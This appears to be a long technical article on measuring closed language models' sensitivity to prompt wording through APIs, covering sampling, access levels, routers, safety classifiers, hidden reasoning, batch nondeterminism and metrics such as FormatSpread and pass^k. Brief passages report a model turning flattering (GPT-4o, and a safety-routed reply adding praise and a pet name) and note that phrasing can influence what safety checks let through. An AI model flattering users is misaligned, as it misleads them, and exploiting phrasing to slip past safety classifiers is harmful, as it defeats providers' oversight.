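# Reliability of Closed-Source Language Models under Changes of Input, and How They Are Audited from Outside

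## Closed models, input variation and levels of access

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets by training the program on a large amount of text. A closed-source model (also called closed-weight or proprietary) is one whose weights the developer keeps private. Outsiders use it through a chat product or an application programming interface (API). An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and inspect. The strongest models on the market, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are closed.

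A firm that builds on a closed model wants to know whether the answer will still be right when a customer phrases the question differently. The firm can ask the question both ways and compare the answers, but the rewording may not be the cause of any difference. Because of how these models produce text, the same question in the same words can also get two different answers.

### How a model produces text

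The software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. "Unreliable" might become "un", "reli" and "able". From the whole sequence the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for what comes next. A standard formula then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

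The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer sequence. A 300-token answer takes 300 draws, and a different draw early in the answer can change everything after it.

$T$ is the temperature, which controls how random the draws are. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, they have probabilities of roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* gives the permitted range as 0 to 2, though not every model accepts the setting.

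Two further settings narrow the list of candidate tokens before one is drawn. Top-K keeps only the K most likely tokens, and top-P keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to P. In an example from Google's documentation, tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a top-P of 0.5 keeps A and B and drops C. Some APIs also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, so that a user can see how likely each token was.

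### Changes that should matter and changes that should not

Input variation means changing the prompt in a way that should not affect whether the answer is right. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis from the University of Potsdam, reviews the kinds that researchers have tried: paraphrases of the instruction, changes of format such as separators, capitals and spacing, typing errors, and different labels or orders for the options in a multiple-choice question. Renaming the people or objects in a problem also counts, as does replacing its numbers with others that keep the difficulty the same. New numbers change the correct answer, so the tester has to compare whether the model is right each time, not whether its answers match.

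Other edits should change the answer, such as inserting "not" into a question or changing the one condition that determines a riddle's answer. A model that gives the same answer after such an edit has made a mistake. Perfect consistency is therefore a poor goal, because a model could achieve it by giving the same answer to every input.

As an invented example of unwanted sensitivity, suppose a model is asked "Which city lies further north, Rome or New York?" and gives "Rome", the correct answer by about a degree of latitude, a probability of 0.55 and "New York" 0.45. Suppose also that swapping the two cities in the question swaps these probabilities. At a temperature near zero, the model always answers the first version correctly and the second incorrectly. At a temperature of 1, asking each version once produces two different answers 50.5% of the time, but asking the first version twice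 does so 49.5% of the time. The wording has a real effect at both temperatures, but at a temperature of 1 this comparison barely shows it.

Sadrieh's experiments suggest that how well a phrasing works depends largely on the question, so users can't simply learn a set of good phrasings. Across four open-weight models, the interaction between phrasing and question accounted for 54% of the variability on individual questions, and for more than 70% on some tasks. A phrasing that helped on one question could hurt on another, and one template was rarely the best or the worst throughout. Closed models may behave differently, but with them too, two phrasings can have the same average score and still produce different results on many individual questions.

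### Reliability and average accuracy

Average accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Reliability means being right every time, across repeated runs and equivalent inputs. A model that scores 95% might miss the same five questions in a hundred on every run, or a different five each time. Anyone automating a task would plan differently for each case.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, built a test around this gap at Google. It has 544 elementary questions, more than half of them about images, in 136 families of four. Each family consists of an original and three variants with renamed entities, reordered clauses or altered visual details. People working alone with pen and paper got 90.8% of the originals right. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, and from the number $c$ of correct answers Kelly and colleagues computed two scores:

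$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{c}{6} \qquad\qquad \text{pass\^{}4} = \binom{c}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}$$

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass^4 is the chance that four answers picked from the six are all correct. A question that a model answers correctly five times out of six scores 83% on pass@1 but only 33% on pass^4. The family score is the product of the pass^4 scores of the family's four questions, which is the chance that all 16 picked answers are correct.

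Models with similar pass@1 scores can have very different family scores. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on pass@1 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2%, a difference of 6.6 points, but their family scores were 92.4% and 63.0%, a difference of 29.4 points. Part of the wider gap comes from compounding, since the family score gives a model 16 chances to fail. If errors were independent, the family scores would be only about 70% and 23%. The measured scores are higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times and half from questions that it got right only sometimes, a split that average accuracy doesn't show.

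These percentages do not measure failure rates in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it in four tries. They screened the variants in a similar way against seven models. Some variants also change the answer, so a low family score can reflect sensitivity to wording, small changes in the task, and chance.

It is less clear how fast reliability is improving. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (February 2026) tested 15 models as agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps. It found that 24 months of rapid gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, and that much more accurate models were still inconsistent from run to run and brittle under rephrasing. The newer results from Kelly and colleagues, on single questions, include at least one large jump. Between Claude Fable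 5.1 and 5.2, the family score rose from 49.7% to 73.7%, while accuracy rose from 85.7% to 93.4%. The tasks differ too much for either finding to overturn the other, but assessments of reliability go out of date quickly.

### Levels of access

How well an outsider can measure a model's sensitivity to changes of input depends on their level of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024) sets out the usual terms for AI, which come from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some further information, such as token probabilities. White-box access adds the weights, the activations (the intermediate values the network computes) and the gradients. A gradient measures how much the output would shift if a particular weight or part of the input changed slightly. Gradients are very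 useful for studying sensitivity because they help identify the words an answer depends on and the rewordings likely to change it.

Researchers draw the borders between these levels differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning, which is further training on data the auditor chooses, as white-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box and only fine-tuning with a custom training objective as white-box. They also count access to the model's raw reasoning as black-box, whereas Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, place it one level higher. The most practical disagreement is over training data. Hurel and colleagues, writing for the British defence think tank RUSI with support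 from Google, include it in white-box access. Casper and colleagues put it in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, along with documentation and source code. Their separation fits open-weight models better, since a developer can publish the weights without disclosing anything about the data.

In the narrower usage, raw reasoning and fine-tuning are grey-box extras, and training data is treated separately. On that basis, the levels offer roughly the following to someone measuring sensitivity.

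| | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frozen copy of the model | Only on the provider's word | Only on the provider's word, or by agreement | Yes, if the auditor holds the weights |
| Exact token probabilities | No; repeated sampling gives estimates | Often, for the likeliest tokens | Yes, for the whole vocabulary |
| Control of randomness | Little or none | Sampling settings, where the provider offers them | Full, on the auditor's own machines |
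| Gradients | No | No | Yes |
| Inspection of training data | No | At most a summary | Only if the developer also discloses it |

The row on probabilities matters because log-probabilities can greatly reduce the number of calls an auditor needs. In the Rome example, an auditor with log-probabilities can read off 0.55 and 0.45 from one call per version. Without them, the auditor has to count answers and needs about 200 calls per version before the gap is twice its standard error. Charnock and colleagues note more generally that probabilities let evaluators estimate performance directly instead of relying on samples. This works best for a model that answers at once. If the model writes out some reasoning first, the probability of the final word depends on that reasoning, which can differ between runs, so the auditor needs repeated runs again.

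The leading commercial APIs now offer less of the grey-box column than commercial APIs used to. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-P and log-probabilities from any request that uses reasoning. Reasoning can be turned off in GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna but not in GPT-6 Astra, which also can't be fine-tuned. Anthropic's migration guide for Claude Opus 5 warns that setting temperature, top-P or top-K to anything other than the default produces an error, and that the API omits the text of the model's reasoning unless the user asks for a summary. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite accept requests containing these settings but ignore them, as Schmalbach reported in a July 2026 blog post on Google's migration guide. This is arguably worse for researchers than an error message, because an experiment meant to run at temperature zero would run at some other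 temperature without warning.

Users also cannot rely on a seed, a number that fixes the starting point of the random draws so that a second run should repeat the first. OpenAI has deprecated its seed setting and never guaranteed identical results. Google likewise promises only a "best effort" in *Content generation parameters*.

### One changed answer, several possible causes

Suppose an auditor puts the Rome question to a closed model on Monday and gets "Rome", then swaps the cities on Tuesday and gets "New York". The new wording may have changed the answer, or the difference may be due to chance, since the model might have given either answer to either version.

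The software around the model is a third candidate. Hurel and colleagues distinguish a model, the trained network, from a system, which adds an interface, data pipelines and safety filters, and an API request always goes to a system. Sometimes the network that answers also differs from the one requested. For instance, Anthropic offers an optional setting that passes requests refused by Claude Opus 5 to another model.

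The provider may also have updated something overnight. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes one model name, chat-latest, whose underlying version "will be regularly updated". OpenAI also offers snapshots, which its *GPT-6 Astra* page presents as a way to lock in one version so that behaviour stays consistent. A snapshot is the closest an ordinary customer can get to a frozen copy, but the customer cannot inspect it to confirm that it is unchanged, and it lasts only as long as the provider keeps it running. Kelly and colleagues met this problem at Google itself. They had used Gemini 3.5 Flash to screen their variants, but by the time of the main test Google had retired it and was routing its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so they left it out of the results. Charnock and colleagues argue for sustained access to the same version, even after newer ones replace it, because independent evaluators cannot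 otherwise repeat an evaluation.

Careful design removes some of the doubt. Asking each version of the prompt many times shows how much of the difference chance could explain. Alternating the two versions within the same hour makes an update likely to affect both about equally. The surrounding software is much harder to control for, because a filter or router may itself react to the wording. Casper and colleagues note that black-box access does not let an auditor study such filters apart from the rest of the system. If a phrase in one version trips a filter or sends the request to a cheaper model, the answers will differ consistently, just as they would if the network itself were sensitive to that phrase. With an open-weight model, the experimenter can keep the weights, software and random draws fixed and change only the words.

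## What happens between the prompt and the answer

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a closed model gives equally good security advice however a customer phrases the request. The auditor writes two versions of one question: "Which weak settings should we check for on our web server?" and "Which weak settings would let an attacker into our web server?" A good answer to either lists much the same faults. Each request passes through the provider's served system, meaning everything that acts on it before the answer comes back. That system may add instructions, pick a model, screen the request and generate private reasoning. It then samples the answer's tokens on hardware that other customers are using at the same time. Any of these steps can make the two answers differ, and the auditor sees very little of them.

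### The chat product and the API

An auditor can send the question through a chat product or the API, and the same model name can refer to a different version in each. In August 2026 OpenAI tuned a version of GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday conversation. According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), this version is available only in ChatGPT's Chat tab, and the version behind Work and Codex, OpenAI's products for longer tasks and for coding, did not change. A sensitivity score for "GPT-5.6 Sol" therefore needs to be reported with the product or API the tester used.

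Other differences depend on what the customer pays. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, a help article from June 2026, lists the context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) for the fast version of that model as 16,000 tokens on the free plan, 32,000 on Plus and 128,000 on Pro. Automated safeguards also differ between the API and Codex, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*.

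Auditors mostly use the API because it is built for sending thousands of requests from a program. OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT prohibit extracting data automatically, so an outsider who follows them can't run a large scripted test of the product that most people use. API tests are the closest substitute, but they may miss steps that exist only in the chat product.

### Hidden instructions

The model may receive more text than the user typed. A provider can place a system message before the conversation, and a business that builds on the API can add a developer message. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training models to follow the system message over the developer message, and the developer message over the user's. In ChatGPT, the user's custom instructions and chosen personality can also affect the answer, and changes to these settings apply immediately to all chats, including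 existing ones.

Providers can edit the system prompt without changing the model's weights. When GPT-4o became too flattering in spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew the newest version and adjusted the system prompt of the version that stayed in service. OpenAI considers such edits easy to make but less effective than further training.

An API customer can see their own developer message but not anything the provider adds. Asking the model to recite its instructions does not reliably reveal these additions, since OpenAI tests its models on their ability to withhold secret information in the system message from the user.

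If the hidden text is identical for both versions of the server question, it can produce a difference only in combination with the wording. For example, an instruction to be careful with requests about attacks would affect only the version that contains "attacker". The auditor would then be measuring the effect of a rule that the provider could delete the next day. Newer models may be more susceptible to this. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra follows long instructions better than earlier models but can also be more sensitive to its context, and that one unclear line in an instruction file may cause it to stop work early.

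### Routing between models

GPT-5, as OpenAI first described it in August 2025, consisted of a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router, which is software that chose between them in real time. The router based its choice on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools needed, and the user's explicit intent. OpenAI's example of explicit intent was a prompt containing the words "think hard about this", so a prompt's wording was supposed to influence which model answered.

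OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as users switching models by hand, so the same prompt could be sent to a different model a month later. Once a user reached a usage limit, a mini version of each model handled further prompts. API customers could avoid the router by calling the reasoning models directly.

A router can produce a large false effect of wording. If the reasoning model answers the server question well 95% of the time and the fast model 80%, and the router sends one phrasing to each, the auditor records a 15-point difference between the phrasings, even if rewording changes neither model's performance.

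In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a router for safety as well. It had announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced on Simon Willison's blog that the switch happened message by message and was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

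*Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a self-published investigation, gives an example of different models answering two versions of the same request. The model the user had selected, gpt-5, answered "Distil that last reply for me". A model labelled gpt-5-chat-safety answered "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me", which only adds praise and a pet name. One pair from one set of chat records is weak evidence, and the earlier conversation may also have affected the routing. Still, the example fits Turley's description of a router that works message by message.

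Since then, the split between fast and reasoning models has largely disappeared. In June 2026, with GPT-5.5, ChatGPT's Instant option could still switch to Thinking by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that users might not see any sign of the switch when the reasoning was brief, though those with access to the model picker could turn switching off. In August, a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, replaced the pair for Plus and Pro subscribers, who could use a slider to set how much reasoning went into each answer. OpenAI said it wanted consistency, so that asking for more reasoning would no longer feel like switching models.

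According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for October 2026, subscribers on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans get GPT-6 Sol, except that the "Pro" reasoning option uses GPT-6 Astra. The notes list GPT-6 Luna for free users, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists GPT-5.6 Luna. One of the two documents may be out of date.

The user's plan and chosen level of thought now determine most of what the router used to control, and neither depends on the wording of a prompt. However, when GPT-6.1 Terra became available in Work in late October, OpenAI noted that some subscribers' default presets might use it instead of GPT-6.1 Sol, so two people using the defaults could be using different models. It is also hard to tell from outside whether the safety routing of 2025 still runs in the same form.

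### Safety classifiers and fallback models

A safety classifier is a separate program that estimates whether a request or an answer belongs to a risky category. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists a cybersecurity classifier, which Claude Opus 5 already had, and a new one for biology. When a classifier declines a request, the API returns a successful response with the stop reason "refusal" and a field that names the policy area. If the developer has turned on fallback to another model, the default is the model Anthropic recommends for that category.

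OpenAI's checks on biology and cybersecurity requests can be harder to spot. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a check may delay the answer, which then either continues or never appears. An auditor whose request passes may notice only a slow response. OpenAI advises people whose legitimate requests fail to try again with a narrower scope and to leave out unnecessary exploit details. It adds that rewording does not change whether a request is allowed, but its advice implies that phrasing has some influence on what the checks let through.

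A classifier can also send a request to a different model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, written for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, describes classifiers that sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cybersecurity skills. OpenAI expected this to affect only a very small share of traffic, but an audit made up of security questions would trigger this rerouting far more often than ordinary use does.

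Some invented numbers show how much this could distort a test. Suppose a model answers both versions of the server question well 95% of the time, the fallback model manages 80%, and the classifier flags the "attacker" version one time in five and the other version never. With the fallback on, the "attacker" version scores

$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.80 = 0.92,$$

which is three points below the other version. With the fallback off, and with refusals counted as wrong answers, it scores 76%, which is 19 points below. The network itself is not sensitive to the wording in either case.

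The right number depends on the purpose of the test. A customer who needs an answer loses it one time in five, so 19 points fairly describes the service. To make a claim about the network, the auditor should turn fallback off, count refusals separately and compare only the answered requests. Even then, if the classifier tends to flag harder questions, leaving out refusals will inflate the score of the version it flags more often.

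The audit can also change the conditions of the test. OpenAI may temporarily limit access to the models it classifies as most capable at cybersecurity while it reviews suspicious activity, so a long run of questions about breaking into computer systems could stop partway through.

### Hidden reasoning

Most of the strongest models now write out reasoning before they answer, and their providers withhold that text. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, the API never returns the raw reasoning and gives a summary only on request. It does report the number of reasoning tokens used, which can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands. By default, Claude Opus 5.5 returns reasoning blocks with no text in them. Anthropic also warns that the API may decline requests that push the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in the answer. Testers who add "show all your reasoning" as a harmless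 variation should check that it doesn't cause refusals.

Wording can also affect how much a model reasons. OpenAI's models use fewer reasoning tokens when a task seems simple, so a phrasing that makes the server question look like a serious investigation might get more reasoning, and a better answer, than one that makes it look like routine maintenance. Such a difference would be a real effect of wording, but it would partly reflect the effort setting and might shrink at a higher one. The count of reasoning tokens is the auditor's best clue to whether this has happened.

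The reasoning-token count helps catch a scoring mistake. Reasoning tokens use up the same output limit as the answer, so a model can reach the limit before it produces any visible text. A phrasing that leads to longer reasoning will hit a tight limit more often, and a script that doesn't check for this will mark the empty responses as wrong. OpenAI suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and the answer at first.

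Auditors could once avoid much of this by turning reasoning off. Claude Opus 5 allowed that at "high" effort and below, but Claude Opus 5.5 returns an error, and GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also reject requests for no reasoning. Anthropic gives no reason for the change. Some of OpenAI's smaller models still offer the option, and Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* describe a setting for Claude Sonnet 5.5 that turns off the reasoning at the start of a response.

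Effort is the main control that remains. It defaults to "high" on Claude Opus 5 and "medium" on Claude Opus 5.5, so someone who runs the same script on both without specifying effort may find a difference in sensitivity that comes partly from the setting. Specifying the same level for both doesn't make them equivalent, because Anthropic finds that the newer model tends to think more per turn at the same setting.

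#### Reasoning tied to an unedited conversation

Sensitivity tests on longer conversations have also become harder because Claude Opus 5.5 now comes with a check for changes to earlier input. The API returns the model's reasoning as an unreadable block, and the check covers everything before that block, including the system prompt, the tools and every earlier message. The obvious way to test whether one word in the first message changes the model's third answer is to copy the conversation, edit that word and resend everything, including the earlier reasoning, but the edit would fail the check. According to Anthropic, a failed check may or may not produce an error.

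Anthropic enforces the check for everyone on Claude Fable 5.2. On Claude Fable 5.1, the error is the default only for accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, so two auditors who run the same script could get different behaviour.

OpenAI has a similar rule from GPT-6.2 onwards. If a customer edits or inserts content before a piece of stored reasoning, the API removes the reasoning and lists the removal in a field of the response. OpenAI also removes reasoning when a customer changes model family or account. It describes that removal as a safeguard against distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's outputs, and presents the new rule as an extension of that safeguard.

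When an auditor edits a word in a conversation, the original keeps its earlier reasoning but the edited copy loses it. This can make the comparison unfair, because a changed answer may be due to the missing reasoning rather than the edited word. The auditor can avoid this by generating both conversations again from the first message, but this adds randomness because the model's intermediate answers will then differ too. If the API allows it, the auditor can instead leave the earlier reasoning out of both copies.

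### Sampling settings that providers have removed

The auditor has little control over the next step, the random draw of tokens. As the previous section described, OpenAI's GPT-6 models accept no settings for temperature, top-P or log-probabilities while reasoning is on. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't run without reasoning, so these settings are never available on them. The same is true of GPT-6.2 Astra if the rule for GPT-6 carries over. The smaller models that can run without reasoning accept the settings in that mode, but OpenAI recommends it for quick jobs such as classification, and sensitivity may well be different there.

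OpenAI gives no reason for the restriction. Preventing distillation is a plausible reason to withhold log-probabilities, since they give someone trying to copy the model more information than the text alone, but it explains the loss of temperature control less well.

Anthropic has also restricted sampling settings model by model. Its list of changes in Opus 5.5 does not mention restoring the sampling settings that Opus 5 rejected. In October 2026 the company extended the restriction to Haiku, its cheapest line, warning that requests written for Claude Haiku 4.5 could fail on Claude Haiku 5.5 if they used these settings.

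Users sometimes find out about such changes by trial and error. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one participant tested four models with reasoning turned off. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned a server error when asked for more than one. Another participant later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but still got an error from GPT-5.4-mini. The thread contains no notice from OpenAI, and no participant could tell whether the errors were due to a bug or a policy.

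Users also don't control watermarking. Since November 2026, text from Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 has carried a statistical mark on some platforms, which lets Anthropic recognise it later. On Sonnet 4.6 the mark may be missing if the user changes temperature, top-P or top-K, which suggests that it works by adjusting how the software draws tokens. Anthropic does not report any effect on the answers. Any effect is probably small, but auditors have no unmarked text at the default settings to compare with.

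### Why identical prompts differ even at temperature zero

Even if providers restored the temperature setting, a temperature of zero would not guarantee identical answers to identical prompts. At temperature zero the software always takes the token with the highest score, but the scores vary slightly from run to run because of the way computers add.

A computer stores numbers with limited precision and rounds after each addition, so the result can depend on the order. Many language models use a 16-bit number format called bfloat16, in which the next number after 256 is 258. Adding 256, 1 and 1 from left to right gives

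$$(256 + 1) + 1 = 256,$$

because 257 does not exist in the format and rounds back down to 256 both times. Adding the two ones first gives

$$256 + (1 + 1) = 258.$$

Chips usually keep running totals in a more precise format, so the real errors are much smaller, but they arise in the same way. One pass through a large network involves billions of additions.

The order of addition can change with the number of requests from other customers. A server runs many requests through the network together, as a batch, because this uses the chip far more efficiently. Other customers' words don't mix into the auditor's request, but the size of the batch affects how the software divides up the arithmetic. With a large batch, there is enough work for each core of the chip to add whole sums from start to finish. With a small batch, many cores would otherwise be idle, so the software splits each sum into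 pieces, gives the pieces to several cores and then combines the partial totals. In the example above, one core working alone gets 256, but two cores get 258 if one takes the 256 and the other takes the two ones. Batch size depends on how busy the service is, which customers can't see.

A tiny error usually makes no difference, because one token scores well above the rest. Occasionally two candidates are almost tied. If "firewall" scores 14.002 and "password" scores 14.001, an error of two thousandths can reverse their order, and all the later text follows from a different word.

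In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open-weight Qwen model from Alibaba the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

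The researchers then rewrote the three operations that add up long lists of numbers (normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention) so that each added them in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. After this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix also slowed the software. In a separate speed test on a smaller Qwen model, the time for one job rose from 26 seconds to 42. The figure of 80 comes from one prompt and one model, and would differ for other prompts. The drop to a single answer is better evidence because it shows that batch size caused the variation in this case.

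Anyone who runs an open-weight model can apply the same fix, but only the provider can apply it to a closed model, because the provider chooses the software and controls the batches. OpenAI's API used to return a "system fingerprint", a code for the configuration behind the model, which gave users a rough warning of changes that might affect repeatability. OpenAI has now deprecated it.

Researchers had measured the problem before this explanation appeared. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil et al., 2024) ran five models ten times each on eight common tasks, using settings meant to make the output repeatable. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs, and no model gave repeatable accuracy on every task. The study also scored each model on the best of its ten answers to every question, then on the worst, and the gap between the two scores reached 70%. Those models are now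 old, so the figures are not estimates for current ones, but they show that a single run at temperature zero was never a safe baseline for testing changes in wording.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (January 2026) examined token probabilities instead of finished text. Its measurements on open-weight models showed clear variation for tokens with probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9, and much less for tokens close to 0 or 1. The formula that turns scores into probabilities leads one to expect this. A small error $\Delta z$ in a token's score changes its probability $p$ by roughly

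$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\Delta z.$$

An error of 0.02 in the log-odds moves a probability of 0.5 by 0.005, but a probability of 0.99 by only 0.0002. The noise therefore matters most when the probability is near 0.5, which is also where rewording the prompt is most likely to change the answer.

At ordinary temperatures, random draws probably cause far more variation than batching does. In the Rome example, the draws made two runs of the same question differ almost half the time, and a shift of 0.005 in a probability barely changes that rate. On current closed reasoning models, where the auditor can't choose temperature zero, most run-to-run variation presumably comes from the draws.

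Hidden reasoning adds tokens that both sources of variation can change. Suppose that at temperature zero one token in 10,000 is close enough to a tie for batching to flip it. A 100-token answer then has about a 1% chance of diverging between runs, while 5,000 tokens of reasoning have about a 39% chance. Different lines of reasoning often reach the same conclusion, so the final answers will agree more often than the reasoning does.

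## How sensitivity to wording is measured through an API

Because answers to the same wording vary by chance, an auditor with only API access has to collect many answers to each wording and analyze them statistically.

### The gap between the best and worst format

The bluntest measure is the gap between a model's best and worst scores when only the layout of the prompt changes. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, call this gap the spread:

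$$\text{spread} = \max_i m(p_i, D) - \min_i m(p_i, D),$$

where $m(p_i, D)$ is the model's accuracy on a set of questions $D$ in format $p_i$. Their method, FormatSpread, generates the formats from a small grammar. A prompt such as "Passage: ... || Answer: ..." has field names, a separator after each name and a divider between the fields. The grammar varies the separators, the dividers, the capitals and the numbering of lists, but keeps the field names, so all the formats should mean the same thing.

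Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions would take 320,000 calls for a single task. FormatSpread reduces the number of calls with Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing among options of unknown quality. For each format, the program keeps a probability distribution over its true accuracy. In each round, it draws one value at random from every distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions, and updates that format's distribution. Promising formats therefore get most of the tests. After half the calls have been used, the program tests the format with the lowest draw instead, to find the worst format, starting from the distributions it has already built.

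With 320 formats and 51,200 calls, this search came within one point of the true spread, while dividing the calls equally among the formats came within four. A search that changes one feature at a time and keeps the improvements would probably do badly. Sclar and colleagues tested chains of three formats, each differing from the last by one small change, and accuracy rose or fell steadily along only about a third of the chains, the share expected if the order were random.

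Measuring GPT-3.5 this way cost less than $10 per task on average, with 40,000 calls. A current model that writes 1,000 reasoning tokens per answer would generate 40 million reasoning tokens over the same number of calls.

The method needs answers that a program can mark right or wrong. For GPT-3.5, the program checked whether the output began with the expected answer, so a correct answer after a polite opening was marked wrong. Part of the spread may therefore reflect the form of the answers rather than their content.

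A spread is also hard to interpret without knowing how many formats were tested, because a larger sample tends to include more extreme ones. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 formats to 20 would widen the spread by at least five points on about 17% of tasks. Chance can also widen the spread. Suppose ten formats all have a true accuracy of 80%, and an auditor tests each on its own sample of 100 questions. The standard error of each score is four points, and the best and worst of the ten scores will differ by about 12 points on average, even though the format has no effect. Retesting the two extreme formats on fresh questions removes this bias.

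### Averaging over many wordings

Few users will write the best or the worst prompt. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore recommended summary statistics such as the average score over many paraphrases, according to *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024). Sadrieh reports that Mizrahi's team evaluated 6.5 million instances across 20 models and 39 tasks, and found that paraphrasing a prompt could change the models' ranking as well as their scores.

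The average is easy to compute but expensive, because it requires many answers. In one part of that data, each model answered 100 questions in 136 to 188 formats, or 13,600 to 18,800 answers per task. The average also depends on who wrote the paraphrases. If they resemble a researcher's prompts, it may not reflect how the model performs on what customers type.

PromptEval, the method that Maia Polo and colleagues propose, estimates the score of every wording in a given pool from a small fraction of these answers. The auditor starts with a table that has a row for each wording and a column for each question, and fills in only a few cells. To choose a cell, the program takes one of the wordings with the fewest answers so far, then one of the least-used questions that this wording has not yet had. It then fits a model borrowed from educational testing, in which each wording $i$ has a strength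 $\theta_i$ and each question $j$ a difficulty $\beta_j$:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}.$$

If a wording's strength exceeds a question's difficulty by 1, the predicted chance of a right answer is 73%. The program uses the same difficulty for a question under every wording, so it can distinguish a weak wording from one that happened to get hard questions. More elaborate versions also predict a wording's strength from its text, so the results for one wording affect the estimates for similar ones. For each wording, the program combines the recorded answers with the predicted chances for the questions it skipped.

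The method produces a full distribution of scores, from which an auditor can read any percentile. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest using the median for typical performance, the 95th percentile for what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th for what a user with no knowledge of prompt writing could expect. They tested the method on existing benchmarks with open-weight models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, it estimated percentiles over 100 wordings from about as many answers as it takes to test two wordings in full. The median needed the fewest answers, and the extreme percentiles, which matter most for reliability, needed more.

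The formula has no term for a wording that helps with some questions and hurts with others, a pattern Sadrieh found to be common. If the sampled questions are representative, these effects partly cancel when the program averages over a whole test, so the estimated overall scores can still be accurate. But the mathematical guarantee that the estimates converge on the true values assumes the formula is correct, and the fitted model is poor at predicting which customer's question will fail in which wording.

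### Scores that require every answer to be right

The pass^4 score from the first section extends to any number of attempts. Suppose a model answers the web-server question from the previous section correctly in 17 of 20 runs with one wording and in 12 of 20 with another. For a prompt with $c$ correct answers in $n$ runs, two scores describe what happens in $k$ attempts:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

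Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ answers picked from the $n$ is right, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ are. The two wordings look almost equally good on pass@4, which is 100% for the better wording and 98.6% for the worse one, but pass^4 is 49% for the better wording and 10% for the worse one.

The formula with binomial coefficients is right on average with $k$ or more runs. Raising the observed accuracy to the fourth power is simpler and gives 52% for the better wording, but it overestimates reliability on average because lucky runs raise the fourth power more than unlucky runs lower it.

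For a family of equivalent prompts with $c_j$ correct answers to prompt $j$, Kelly and colleagues define

$$\text{family pass@}k = 1 - \prod_j \frac{\binom{n-c_j}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{family pass\^{}}k = \prod_j \frac{\binom{c_j}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

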